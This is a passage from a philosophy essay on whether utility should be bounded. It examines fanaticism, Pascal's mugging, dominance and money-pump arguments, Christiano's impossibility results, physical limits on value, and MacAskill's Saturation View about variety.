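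Suppose, for example, that a coin determines whether a St Petersburg prize is a gain or a loss. The expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. But changing the sign of every outcome leaves the same gains and losses with the same probabilities. If the gamble were better than nothing, then by the last principle it would also be worse than nothing, so it can be neither better nor worse than nothing.

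### Is continuity a demand of reason?

The argument from these results to an ordinary bounded utility function relies on continuity, so its strength depends heavily on whether a rational agent must obey that axiom. Russell and Isaacs call continuity a technical convenience, which decision theorists assume because it makes the mathematics easier. But Kosonen reports arguments that an agent who breaks any of the four axioms, including continuity, is open to a sure loss.

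Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, gives an example against the continuity axiom. A patient will die within weeks without surgery, which leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. The axiom implies that if the chance of success is low enough, the patient would rather have the remaining weeks. Lehmann does not object to patients who feel that way, but does not think that someone who would take the surgery at any chance above zero is irrational.

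This patient need not be a fanatic. Lehmann considers an argument by the economist Robert Aumann, who thought it unreasonable that a person would risk a long and happy life for any chance, however small, of a good enough prize. Unbounded utility implies that a good enough prize always exists. But if the long and happy life is the best possible outcome, there is no such prize, even if that life is infinitely better than a few more weeks. Aumann's objection therefore supports a limit on how good prizes can be, but not continuity.

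Continuity is easier to accept for ordinary goods than for a prospect like A. People cross a street to buy a newspaper, although crossing slightly raises their risk of death. But applied to A, the axiom requires that a small enough chance of A be worse than one sure life, whatever prizes A contains, and a fanatic has no reason to grant this. The proof shows that fanaticism and continuity conflict once infinite prospects are included, but someone who finds fanaticism plausible can conclude that continuity holds only for finite prospects.

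Countable independence is harder to dismiss, because it assumes nothing about small chances and has much the same support as ordinary independence. Even so, Russell and Isaacs are not sure that it is true. In their example, Methuselah says that, for any probability above zero, he would prefer that chance of enough extra years of life to a sure dollar. His preferences seem coherent, but they violate the axiom if no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar.

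Russell and Isaacs also quote Vann McGee's objection that an agent with bounded utility must at some point be willing to give up a thousand years of happiness in the distant future for a Snickers bar today. Suppose a person's utility for happy years follows the hyperbolic curve with a scale of 1,000 years, and the bar always adds as much utility as the first five minutes of happiness. That person would accept the trade for a thousand years that start about ten million years from now. But if the pleasure of the bar counts towards the same total as the years, its value shrinks too, and the person always prefers the thousand years. McGee's objection therefore depends on the bar's value staying fixed, whereas Methuselah's preferences conflict with the axiom without that assumption.

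### A bound of any height will do

Even if rationality requires every axiom, the theorems show only that a bound exists, not how high it is. The hyperbolic curve satisfies the four axioms, countable independence and Savage's principles whether k is ten lives or 3↑↑↑↑3.

Kosonen points out that an agent can satisfy every axiom and still pay the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal would still hand over his wallet with a hyperbolic utility function whose scale is 10²⁰ happy days. The axioms also permit the opposite mistake, a bound so low that the agent prefers a 10% chance of saving a village to a 9.9% chance of saving everyone on Earth.

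Requiring utility to be bounded, without specifying the bound, does not restrict ordinary behaviour either. If an agent with unbounded utility would make finitely many choices between prospects with finitely many outcomes, and none of the choices is a tie, then an agent whose utility has a high enough bound would make the same choices. A record of an agent's actual choices therefore cannot show that its utility is unbounded.

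The bound in these theorems applies only to the utility function that represents an agent's preferences between prospects, so a total utilitarian can accept the theorems and still hold that the total welfare in the world has no limit.

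## Arguments from dominance and sure loss

A fanatic can avoid the conclusion of the proofs from the axioms by rejecting continuity and the infinite version of independence. Other arguments against unbounded utility rely on assumptions that are harder to reject. They aim to show that an agent whose utility has no upper bound will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off whatever happens.

### A gamble better than all its outcomes

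Beckstead and Thomas use fanaticism alone to construct a gamble that an agent ranks above each of its own prizes. The St Petersburg gamble can have the same feature, but their construction does not rely on expected utility theory or an infinite sum.

For any payoff x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a payoff x₁ so large that a ½ chance of it is better than x₀ for sure. There is also a payoff x₂ such that a ¼ chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, a payoff x₃ such that a ⅛ chance of it is better than x₂ for sure, and so on. If the fanatic counts every life equally and x₀ is one life, the next payoffs could be 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 lives. The generalised St Petersburg gamble gives x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, x₃ with probability ⅛, and so on.

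This gamble brings two principles into conflict:

- Outcome-outcome dominance: if the outcome of A would be at least as good as the outcome of B no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B.
- Prospect-outcome dominance: if A is strictly better than each possible outcome of B, then A is strictly better than B.

The gamble never does worse than a ticket that pays x₃ in the same ⅛ of cases and otherwise nothing, so by the first principle it is at least as good as the ticket. The ticket is better than getting x₂ for certain, so the gamble is too. The same reasoning works for every payoff, so the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes. By the second principle, it must then be better than itself, which is impossible.

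A fanatic with transitive preferences must therefore reject one of the two principles. Beckstead and Thomas find outcome-outcome dominance more compelling, since rejecting it means denying that an option that can't turn out worse than another is at least as good. Rejecting prospect-outcome dominance is also strange. Suppose A and B are independent gambles of this kind. However B turns out, the fanatic would rather have A than the result, even though A is no better than B.

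A fanatic who gives up only prospect-outcome dominance is also committed to Pascal's original wager. Fanaticism implies that any chance of a large enough finite reward, however small the chance, is better than any given sure good, and the same chance of an infinite reward is at least as good as that. The result, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, is that any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite good, however large.

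An agent with bounded utility satisfies both principles. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it can't be higher than all of them. On the hyperbolic curve with k = 10¹⁰, the construction fails at the eighth payoff because the seventh, about 460 million lives, has a utility of 0.044, while a 1/256 chance of any payoff is worth less than 0.004.

### Paying not to know

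A money pump is a series of choices that an agent's preferences lead it to make and that guarantee it a loss. Russell and Isaacs describe one for agents with unbounded utility. In a version of their case, the agent values every dollar equally and holds ticket A, a St Petersburg gamble with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. A dealer offers to tell the agent, for free, what A will pay. The agent knows that the dealer will then offer, for a $100 fee, to replace A with ticket B, which has the same prizes and chances but depends on new coin tosses.

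Suppose the agent listens and learns that A will pay $1,024. The agent values ticket B more than any finite sum, even after the fee, so it swaps. It would swap whatever amount it heard, because every amount is finite.

An agent that listens therefore ends up with B minus $100. Before the agent learns anything, A and B are equally good, so B minus $100 is worse than A. An agent that foresees this will pay the dealer $50 to say nothing, since A minus $50 is better than B minus $100. Yet it could have kept A without paying anything by listening and then declining the swap.

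A bounded agent whose utility for dollars follows the hyperbolic curve with k = 10¹⁰ values a ticket at about $33, so it would never pay $100 for a new one. If the fee were $20, it would swap a result of $8 or less and keep anything higher, so hearing the result would help it.

The fanatic might resolve in advance to decline the swap. But once it learns that A will pay only $2, keeping that resolution means turning down a ticket it considers far better.

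### McGee's bets

Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) uses an infinite series of bets instead. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable but together lose money in every case. According to Krishnaswami's summary on LessWrong, McGee assumes that the agent has unbounded utility and assigns a positive probability to each of infinitely many states of the world.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes the bets. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table shows how many dollars each bet pays, depending on which toss lands tails. The agent values each dollar equally.

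| | Never | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | | −46 | 0.03125 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 also wins $93 if the first tails comes on toss 5. From each bet to the next, the possible loss doubles and increases by another $2, while the possible gain doubles and increases by another $3. Every bet has a positive expected value. For example, bet 3 is worth −$10 × ¼ + $21 × ⅛ = $0.125. But whichever toss is the first to land tails, the agent wins one bet and loses $1 more than those winnings on the next. Bet 1 also covers the case in which the coin never lands tails, which has a probability of zero.

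With only the first three bets, the agent loses $1 if tails first comes on toss 1 or 2, wins $21 if it comes on toss 3, and otherwise breaks even. The fourth bet turns the $21 win into a $1 loss and adds a $45 win if tails first comes on toss 4. Each new bet postpones the win by one toss and roughly doubles it, so the expected value of the first N bets rises towards $2, but with all the bets in place the agent doesn't win on any toss.

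A bound on utility stops this process because the utility of winning can't keep doubling. On the symmetric hyperbolic curve with k = 10¹⁰ dollars, the agent takes the first 15 bets and refuses the rest.

The obvious reply is that nobody can take infinitely many bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes McGee, who grants that mortals need not worry about this in practice but would find it surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices to make. The reply weakens McGee's argument somewhat, but it doesn't affect the argument about the dealer with the two tickets, because that requires only two decisions from the agent.

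In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky replies that the infinite set of bets is worth −$1, although the value of the first N bets approaches a positive limit as N grows. The decision about the whole set therefore need not be the limit of the decisions about the first N bets. An agent could take a vast number of the bets and stop. Yudkowsky compares this to an offer to pay any whole number of dollars the agent names. Every number is worse than the next, but that doesn't mean the agent should name none.

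He adds that a bound would not remove the problem. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed the utility of $1, and someone offers it 75 cents tomorrow in place of 50 cents today, then 87.5 cents the day after in place of the 75 cents, and so on. If the agent accepts every exchange, it never receives any money.

The point about endless postponement is fair, but McGee's bets have a different flaw. If utility is bounded and varies continuously with the agent's final winnings, the expected utility of the first N bets must approach the expected utility of all of them as N grows. Bets that each raise expected utility then can't add up to a sure loss. This result doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's exchanges, because never being paid is very different from being paid 99 cents very late.

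### Satan's apple and the power to bind oneself

Arntzenius and colleagues defend unbounded utility with a story about Eve, whose utility may be bounded. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Satan points out that, whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden.

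If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. Taking each piece is better whatever she does about the rest, but it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. She should take some large finite number, although no choice is best. The same answer works for McGee's bets if the agent decides about all of them at once.

If Eve decides about one piece at a time but can commit herself to stopping after a million pieces, she stays in the Garden. If she can't commit herself, and is sure that her present choice has no effect on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. In their view, she loses the Garden because she can't commit herself, and she has done nothing irrational. The same defence applies to an agent who takes all of McGee's bets one by one and to the agent who pays the dealer $50.

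They also give a case in which two people each make only one choice. A lottery fixes the values of two tickets so that each has an infinite expected value and one is always worth twice as much as the other. If either ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2. If either is worth more than $1, the other is worth double that amount with probability 3/7 and half with probability 4/7, so on average it is worth 8/7 as much.

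Two friends who share their winnings sit in separate rooms, and each learns the value of a different ticket. Each can pay one cent to receive the value of the other ticket minus the value of their own. Each expects to gain by paying, whatever value they see. But if both pay, the differences cancel and together they lose two cents. They have no conflict of interest, yet an agreement not to pay won't help unless it is binding.

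*Satan, Saint Peter* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) examines several proposed solutions to cases like these, including binding oneself, and concludes that if the solutions fail, the cases show that money-pump arguments are invalid. Sure-loss arguments against unbounded utility are therefore weak whether or not binding works. If it works, the fanatic can avoid the loss, and if it doesn't, even agents with no obvious defect in their preferences can suffer one.

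Arntzenius and colleagues go further and argue that McGee's puzzle has little to do with unbounded utility. They split each bet among many people, so that nobody can lose more than $1. Four people share bet 2, for example, and each stands to lose $1 or gain $2.25. Each person's bet is favourable even if their utility is bounded, but the group is certain to lose a dollar.

As with the orphan mugger, capping each person's utility doesn't help here, but an agent that acts for the whole group and caps their total utility would refuse the later bets.

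The excuse about binding also doesn't answer the argument from the generalised St Petersburg gamble. That argument involves only a ranking of options, not a series of choices, so the fanatic still has to give up one of the two dominance principles.

### Christiano's contradictions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano derives further contradictions of this kind in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). He assumes that an agent has preferences over all probability distributions, including those with infinitely many outcomes, but he doesn't assume that a utility function represents them. His first result shows that three conditions are inconsistent:

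- The agent never prefers both A to B and B to A.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each worse than an even chance of the next one or nothing.
- Replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Suppose a gamble saves nobody with probability ½, one person with probability ¼, three with probability ⅛, seven with probability 1/16, and so on. Each outcome is then replaced with a coin toss between saving nobody and the next outcome in the series. Instead of saving nobody, the agent gets an even chance of saving one person; instead of saving one, it gets an even chance of saving three, and so on.

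Each replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better. But the new gamble saves one person with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, three with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on, and nobody with the remaining probability of ½. This is the same as the original gamble, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

This proof doesn't require complete or transitive preferences. But its third condition is close to countable independence, so a fanatic who has rejected that axiom will reject this condition too.

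A second result uses a weaker condition: if every part of a gamble is better than some fixed outcome, so is the whole gamble, and if every part is worse, so is the whole. In return, it assumes that outcomes can get both better and worse without limit. Here is an example, with negative numbers for deaths:

| Probability | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | +1 | −3 | +7 | −15 | +31 | … |

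If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the first pair contributes ½ − ¾ = −¼ of a life, and the second contributes ⅞ − 15/16 = −1/16. Every pair is worse than nothing, so the gamble is too. If we instead leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the pairs contribute +⅛, +1/32 and so on. The first outcome is also good, so the gamble is better than nothing.

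One commenter objected that rearranging an infinite series that doesn't converge is invalid. But the proof applies the dominance condition to two descriptions of the same probability distribution, without ever summing the whole series. An agent whose preferences depend only on probabilities and outcomes must treat the two descriptions alike.

Christiano initially found it hard to think of a more fundamental principle to violate, though he later became more open to giving this one up. He therefore added a result that uses gains and losses of exactly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same probabilities. Each pair in the first grouping cancels exactly, so the whole gamble should be no better or worse than nothing. But if the agent sets the first outcome aside, all the remaining pairs cancel too, leaving a ½ chance of saving one life, which is better than nothing.

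An agent might avoid these problems by considering only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that this restriction fits the spirit of unbounded utility. If a child may one day face infinitely many possible decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, the parents already face infinitely many outcomes when they decide how to raise the child. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, which is a lot to give up to avoid a bound on utility.

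### When credences fall fast enough

A less drastic reply is that unbounded utility does no harm as long as each of the agent's expected utilities converges to a finite number. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example in which each planet in the universe adds one unit of utility and the probability of exactly n planets is 2⁻ⁿ. Utility is unbounded, but the expected utility is ½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2.

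A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* adds that the agent can mix finitely many such prospects, or learn something it had thought possible, without losing convergence. An agent with beliefs like these never holds the kind of ticket the dealer exploits and never faces the gambles in the dominance arguments.

But some attractive ways of assigning probabilities exclude such beliefs. In 2007, Peter de Blanc studied priors that give some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, such as the formal version of Occam's razor that worried Yudkowsky. He proved that if a program can also calculate the agent's utility function, expected utilities under these priors converge only if the function is bounded.

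The same commenter sketches a proof using a program that picks a target utility at random, choosing 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and then searches possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. If utility is unbounded, the search always succeeds, so the program produces a St Petersburg gamble. The program is short, so it has some nonzero prior probability c. However small c is, the program contributes c × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) to expected utility, which is infinite.

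The agent could instead change its prior, for example by lowering the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how much the agent could affect if it were true. Christiano replies that such a penalty may suit claims about the agent's own influence, but not claims about the size of the universe. If one decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there could also be that many people making ordinary decisions.

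Requiring expected utility to converge also makes an agent's beliefs depend on its values. If n planets had a utility of 2ⁿ instead of n, the expected utility in the example would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so an agent with those values would need different beliefs about the same planets. The agent must also give St Petersburg hypotheses a probability of exactly zero, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance that such a hypothesis is true makes the expected utility infinite.

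Even if an agent accepts all this, convergence doesn't protect it from the mugger. Suppose it thinks any mugger's promise has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being true, and the chance of meeting a mugger who promises 10ᵐ lives is 100⁻ᵐ. Before it meets anyone, the expected number of lives from these promises is 10⁻¹⁶ × (1/10 + 1/100 + …), which is tiny. But if a mugger then turns up and promises 10¹⁸ lives, that promise is worth 100 lives in expectation, so the agent pays.

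The agent is safe only if its credence in a promise it has already heard falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and convergence doesn't guarantee that. The agent also remains fanatical about any gamble with known odds. A low enough bound on utility protects it in both cases, whatever promises it expected to hear.

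## Is the bound ad hoc? Reasons drawn from what is valuable

Even if rationality requires some bound on utility, as the theorems suggest, they don't explain why anyone's values should level off. An agent who puts a ceiling on the value of happy lives, and whose only reason is that muggers would otherwise win, invites the charge that the ceiling is ad hoc. This charge combines three complaints:

- Motive: people adopt the bound only to escape the mugger.
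- Height: nothing settles where the ceiling should be.
- Explanation: nothing about lives or happiness explains why more of them should matter less.

A reason for having a bound can answer one objection without answering the others. For example, if physicists could calculate the bound, it would have a definite value, but that wouldn't explain why the ten-billionth life should matter less than the first.

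### Imagining an ideal world

Alice Blair, the blogger who put the bound "very far up", published the three posts of the *Uncommon Utilitarianism* series on LessWrong in October 2025. The last post, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, starts with McGee's bets and the mugging and then turns to introspection.

When Blair tries to imagine an ideal world, every change seems to bring it closer to an optimum, whether the change adds happy people or makes one person extremely happy. If Blair's values were unbounded, there should always be another change that made the world substantially better. Somebody who cared only about the number of paper clips could always find such a change by adding more paper clips.

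A person could notice this about their own values without having heard of a mugger, so it partly answers the complaint about motive. But it is weak evidence for a ceiling. Someone who can't think of further improvements may have run out of ideas even though more value is possible. Gains can also shrink while the total grows without limit, as Bernoulli's logarithm shows. To tell a ceiling from a logarithm, Blair would have to imagine a series of worlds, each with ten times as many people as the last, and find that even these gains shrank towards zero. But few people can imagine the difference between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ lives.

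A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* found the introspection more persuasive than the proofs and tried to explain it. At some point a person is feeling pleasure all the time, or has every preference satisfied, or has everything on the list of things that make a life good. After that, only more time or more people could add value. The commenter worried that, for pleasure, this limit might just reflect how people get used to what they have. Even if the point is right, it limits only how good a single moment can be, so it doesn't stop the long-life mugger or the orphan mugger.

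### The tedium of endless life

An agent near its utility ceiling still chooses every improvement that carries no risk. Another commenter confused utility with enthusiasm in thinking that such an agent would care less and less about each new thing until it was "jaded beyond all caring". But the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person who lived for ever would become jaded.

Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and cold, and she finally refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thought people have reason to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, which don't assume they will be alive, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child. He thought a person with a fixed character would eventually satisfy all these desires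 or lose interest in them, as she did. If her character kept changing, new desires could replace the old ones, but it isn't clear that she now has any reason to want the life of someone so different.

Williams was writing about death, more than thirty years before Yudkowsky named the mugging, so he didn't devise his argument to block it. He also offers boredom as a reason why additional years should matter less. The height of the bound is vague, though, because how soon people get bored depends on their psychology, and some might never get bored.

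The argument from boredom concerns years of life, but the long-life mugger promises happy days, and a day of boredom isn't a happy day. If Williams is right, 10¹⁸ happy days are very hard to provide for one person. That is a reason to doubt that the mugger can provide them, but not a reason to think they would count for less if he did. Boredom would also give the utility curve a different shape, because the utility of a life that becomes worse than death should rise to a peak and then fall. And the argument doesn't apply to the orphan mugger, since hardly anyone thinks 50 years is too long to live.

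### What physics allows

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the laws of physics limit how much value anyone can create. Because the universe is expanding, nobody from Earth can ever reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. The region within that distance can store at most about 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits of information. *The Observer World* (2026) gives a similar figure for the observable universe, about 10¹²² bits, and estimates that all the matter in it could perform about 10¹²¹ elementary operations over its lifetime. A finite number of bits allows only a finite number of states, so one of them must be the best.

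According to Sandberg and Manheim, this holds even for people who consider some goods infinitely better than others. Suppose someone would not give up one unit of A for any amount of B, or one unit of B for any amount of C, and that the universe can hold at most M units of each. Assigning a utility of 1 to each C, M + 1 to each B and (M + 1)² to each A ranks every possible combination correctly. The paper's own formula gives A only M² + 1, which is slightly too low. If M is 10, ten Bs and ten Cs would outweigh one A by 120 to 101. In one of their examples, the Milky Way contains enough matter for 2 × 10⁴³ bananas, so a life worth more than any possible number of bananas need only be worth slightly more than 2 × 10⁴³ of them.

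This is a good answer to the complaint about the bound's height, because nobody chose these numbers. But, as Kosonen warned, a physical limit can be far too high to stop muggers. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the mass of the Milky Way would make about 4 × 10⁴⁰ human bodies, far more than fifty-five trillion orphans. If an agent values lives in proportion to their number up to that limit, its refusal threshold for giving up one life is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴¹, far below Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶. The limit also doesn't explain why more lives should matter less, since every life below it counts in full.

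If Bostrom's mugger really has powers from the Seventh Dimension, outside known physics, the storage capacity of our universe doesn't limit what he can do. Physics gives the agent a reason to think that he is lying, but an agent that is 99.9999% sure of the physics still has to multiply the remaining one-in-a-million chance by whatever number the mugger names. A ceiling on utility, by contrast, limits the value of every outcome, including those in which our physics is wrong.

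Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that it is reasonable to give a small probability to physics that allows infinite value, and that any chance of error in their argument would bring Pascal's wager back. One of the two solutions they suggest is to disregard any probability so low that no possible evidence could persuade the agent that the event had happened. They estimate, generously, that the strongest possible evidence could shift the odds by a factor of about 10 to the power 4.3 × 10¹²². Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is far above the resulting cutoff, so this rule would not exclude it. Yudkowsky's mugger would win even with a probability at the cutoff, because 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger than that factor.

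They also suggest that the usual arguments for maximising expected value don't apply here. One such argument is that luck evens out over many similar gambles, but there is only one question of which physical laws are true. That may be right, but then the agent refuses the mugger because of its attitude to risk, not because of the physical limit.

### Why variety might matter

The most developed attempt to explain a ceiling is the Saturation View, which MacAskill worked out with Christian Tarsney and published as a Forethought draft in April 2026. The draft starts by comparing two worlds, with no risk involved. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that are all very different. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

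MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but nearly every existing theory ranks Homogeneity higher because it has more total welfare, a higher average and less inequality. He thinks this could become a practical question if people learn to create digital minds and copy them at will.

He gives several reasons for thinking that variety is good in itself:

- Most people would not choose to relive their single best moment for ever, even if they knew that they would never feel bored.
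- The original of Michelangelo's *David* seems to be worth more than any of its replicas.
- The first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth.

The idea also has a long history unrelated to Pascal's mugging. Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz held that a perfect God would want to create many kinds of worthwhile life, not only the best kind.

### Types, intensity and illumination

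The theory uses three main concepts:

- A *type* is a qualitative kind of experience, such as awe or contentment. How good an experience is isn't part of its type. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie close together.
- The *intensity* at a type is the total welfare of all experiences of that type, plus a share of the welfare of similar experiences. The share falls to zero as the types become less alike.
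- The *illumination* at a type is a function of its intensity. It rises with intensity along a curve that flattens towards a ceiling.

MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel lit by many tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamps around its type, and the more current a lamp already has, the less brightness any more will add. The value of the world is the illumination added up over the whole landscape. (Bad experiences have an illumination of their own, which the theory subtracts.) If C(t) is the ceiling at type t, I(t) is the intensity there, and φ is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1, a world with only good experiences has the value

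V = Σ C(t) × φ(I(t))

Here is an example with two types, hearing a symphony and reaching a summit. Each has a ceiling of 1, and they are too different to share any intensity. The curve is hyperbolic with a scale of 1, φ(x) = x/(x + 1), which Forethought also uses for illustration.

| Welfare from symphonies | Welfare from summits | Illumination | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.86 and 0 | 0.86 |
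| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.999999 and 0 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 |

Two units of welfare spread over both types are better than any quantity of symphonies alone.

Variety adds less value if the types are alike. Suppose they are two performances of the same symphony, and each experience also adds half its welfare to the intensity of the other type. Two units of the first type then produce intensities of 2 and 1, for a value of 1.17. One unit of each produces intensities of 1.5 and 1.5, for a value of 1.2. Variety adds only 0.03, compared with 0.33 when the types had nothing in common.

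In his responses to the comments, MacAskill says that on this view a second, identical life adds almost as much value as the first. An extra copy adds much less value only when there are already a great many copies.

### From variety to a ceiling

In the example, no world can have a value above 2, because neither type can contribute more than 1. In general, the value of a world can't exceed the sum of the ceilings of all the types, so there is an overall bound if that sum is finite.

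A preference for variety doesn't require a ceiling on each type. If the curve were replaced with a logarithm, ln(1 + x), which also flattens, three units of each of two types would have a total value of 2.77 and six units of one type only 1.95, so variety would still be better. But a logarithm has no ceiling, so it wouldn't stop the mugger.

Forethought's draft contains the stronger judgement that some varied world of excellent lives is better than any number of copies of one life, even an excellent one. This rules out the logarithm, under which anything over 15 units of symphonies beats three units of each type. Someone who thinks that no number of symphonies could beat that mix has to accept a ceiling on what symphonies can contribute. The complaint about explanation then has a real answer, which is that further lives matter less because they repeat what the world already contains.

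Many people will disagree at this point. They may prefer a varied world to a uniform one of the same size, but find it much harder to believe that the varied world is better than a uniform one a trillion trillion times as large. A total utilitarian will say that the last copy in the uniform world enjoys her life as much as the first did. MacAskill accepts that his view probably won't persuade people who don't share the intuition about variety.

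The other requirement, that the ceilings have a finite sum, doesn't follow from valuing variety either. If every new kind of joy is valuable and there are infinitely many possible kinds, the sum may be infinite. A mugger could then succeed by promising enough new kinds of joy. A brain of a given size has only finitely many states, and so presumably only finitely many possible experiences, but a mugger from the Seventh Dimension could offer to build larger brains.

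### The height of the ceiling

MacAskill gives rough figures that can be used to estimate how well his view protects against muggers. He thinks a world close to the upper bound would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. As an example of value levelling off slowly, he supposes that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies of a single type to get more than halfway to the ceiling on that type's value.

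If we count in lives for simplicity, that makes 10²⁴ types with a scale of 10³⁶ lives each. The overall ceiling is then worth 10⁶⁰ lives, and the refusal threshold for giving up one life is 10⁻⁶⁰. Bostrom's mugger wouldn't have to offer variety. At 10¹⁸ copies of one excellent life, the curve for that type is still almost straight, so with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ the promise is worth about 100 lives.

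If the value curve for each type of life flattens sooner, the agent can refuse a mugger who offers copies. Suppose ten lives bring a type halfway to its ceiling. No number of copies is then worth more than about 11 times as much as one life, so at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ the agent refuses. But the mugger can promise 10¹⁸ lives of different types, each of which would add as much value as the life the agent gives up. With 10²⁴ types that all have the same ceiling, no curve can raise the credence below which the agent refuses every offer above 10⁻²⁴.

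An agent will refuse to give up one life to Bostrom's mugger only if the number of types multiplied by the scale of each is at most 10¹⁶. A million types with a scale of 10 billion lives each would just meet this limit. MacAskill has a reason to prefer much larger numbers. They make his theory agree more closely with total utilitarianism in ordinary cases, but they also give the agent less protection against the mugger.

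The view better explains why an agent should stop partway through a series like the devil's deals. In Forethought's draft, the agent should stop when the only way to get ten times as much welfare is to add near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance. A plain bounded function of total welfare gives no such reason for stopping.

### A loss that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that changing Homogeneity into Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. The two-type example shows the conflict. A world with three units of welfare from symphonies and three from summits has a value of 1.5. If the climbers become concert-goers and each is a third better off, nobody has lost anything. But all seven units now belong to one type, so the value of the world falls to 0.875.

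In his responses to the comments, MacAskill says that anyone who values art, knowledge or the natural environment for its own sake must also accept that a world can be worse even though nobody in it is worse off. His view still implies that raising some individuals' welfare without lowering anyone's always makes the world better, as long as every experience stays the same type.

His other reply compares a population to a single life. Someone who chooses a varied life over endless repetition of their best moment makes some of their moments less good than they could have been. This is no real ground for complaint, because the life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, as many utilitarians believe, then the same should be true when variety in a population makes some people's lives less good than they could have been.

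The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person who leads a varied life can enjoy the variety, whereas nobody in Variety lives all the lives. So the reply depends on treating everyone as if they were one person, which is hard to accept. A bounded function of total welfare avoids this problem, since it conflicts with what is better for each person only when there is risk.

MacAskill also describes his view as about the ethics of creating new lives, where a person who is never created has no complaint. But the formula assigns a value to whole worlds, so it also applies to rescues. If the orphans would all have similar lives, saving the last of them adds less value than saving the first, although each has just as much to lose.

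A commenter on the responses suggests that variety could matter even without a ceiling. Suppose that good relationships are part of welfare, and that a relationship with one's own copy is worth less than one with somebody different. The people in Homogeneity would then be worse off than they seem, and a theory that only adds up welfare could explain why Variety is better. The best future might still consist of endless copies of an improved Earth, but the commenter finds that much less objectionable than endless copies of one person. If this is right, the intuition about variety doesn't support a ceiling.

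Another reader worried that if a billion people all have the same sort of moderately good life, the agent might do more good by giving extra resources to a few people with unusual lives than by sharing them equally. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the resources change what those lives are like. Welfare isn't part of a life's type, so inequality never makes a world better when variety stays the same.

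### Distant lives at large numbers

Any theory on which copies matter less makes the value of a life depend on who else exists. Forethought's draft argues that this dependence is weaker in its theory than in others that put a ceiling on value. If two populations have experiences unlike each other's, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. So the ancient Egyptians are relevant to a choice today only if their experiences were like those at stake. If trillions of replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, MacAskill thinks it would be natural to take that into account and prefer to create something new.

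This is a good defence when populations are small or varied. But much of the support for the Saturation View comes from cases with enormous populations, so it is fair to judge the view by those cases too. Suppose the rest of the universe contains 99 units of welfare from symphonies and 9 from summits. On the curve in the example, a little more welfare from summits then adds 100 times as much value as the same amount from symphonies. Because of what people enjoy elsewhere, the agent would rather give one climber an hour of happiness than give 99 concert-goers an equally happy hour.

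A larger background doesn't solve the problem. Like the theories that Tarsney and Thomas studied, the Saturation View then comes to agree with an additive theory other than total utilitarianism. If both backgrounds grow in the same proportion, the agent eventually adds welfare with fixed weights, and a climber's welfare counts 121 times as much as a concert-goer's.

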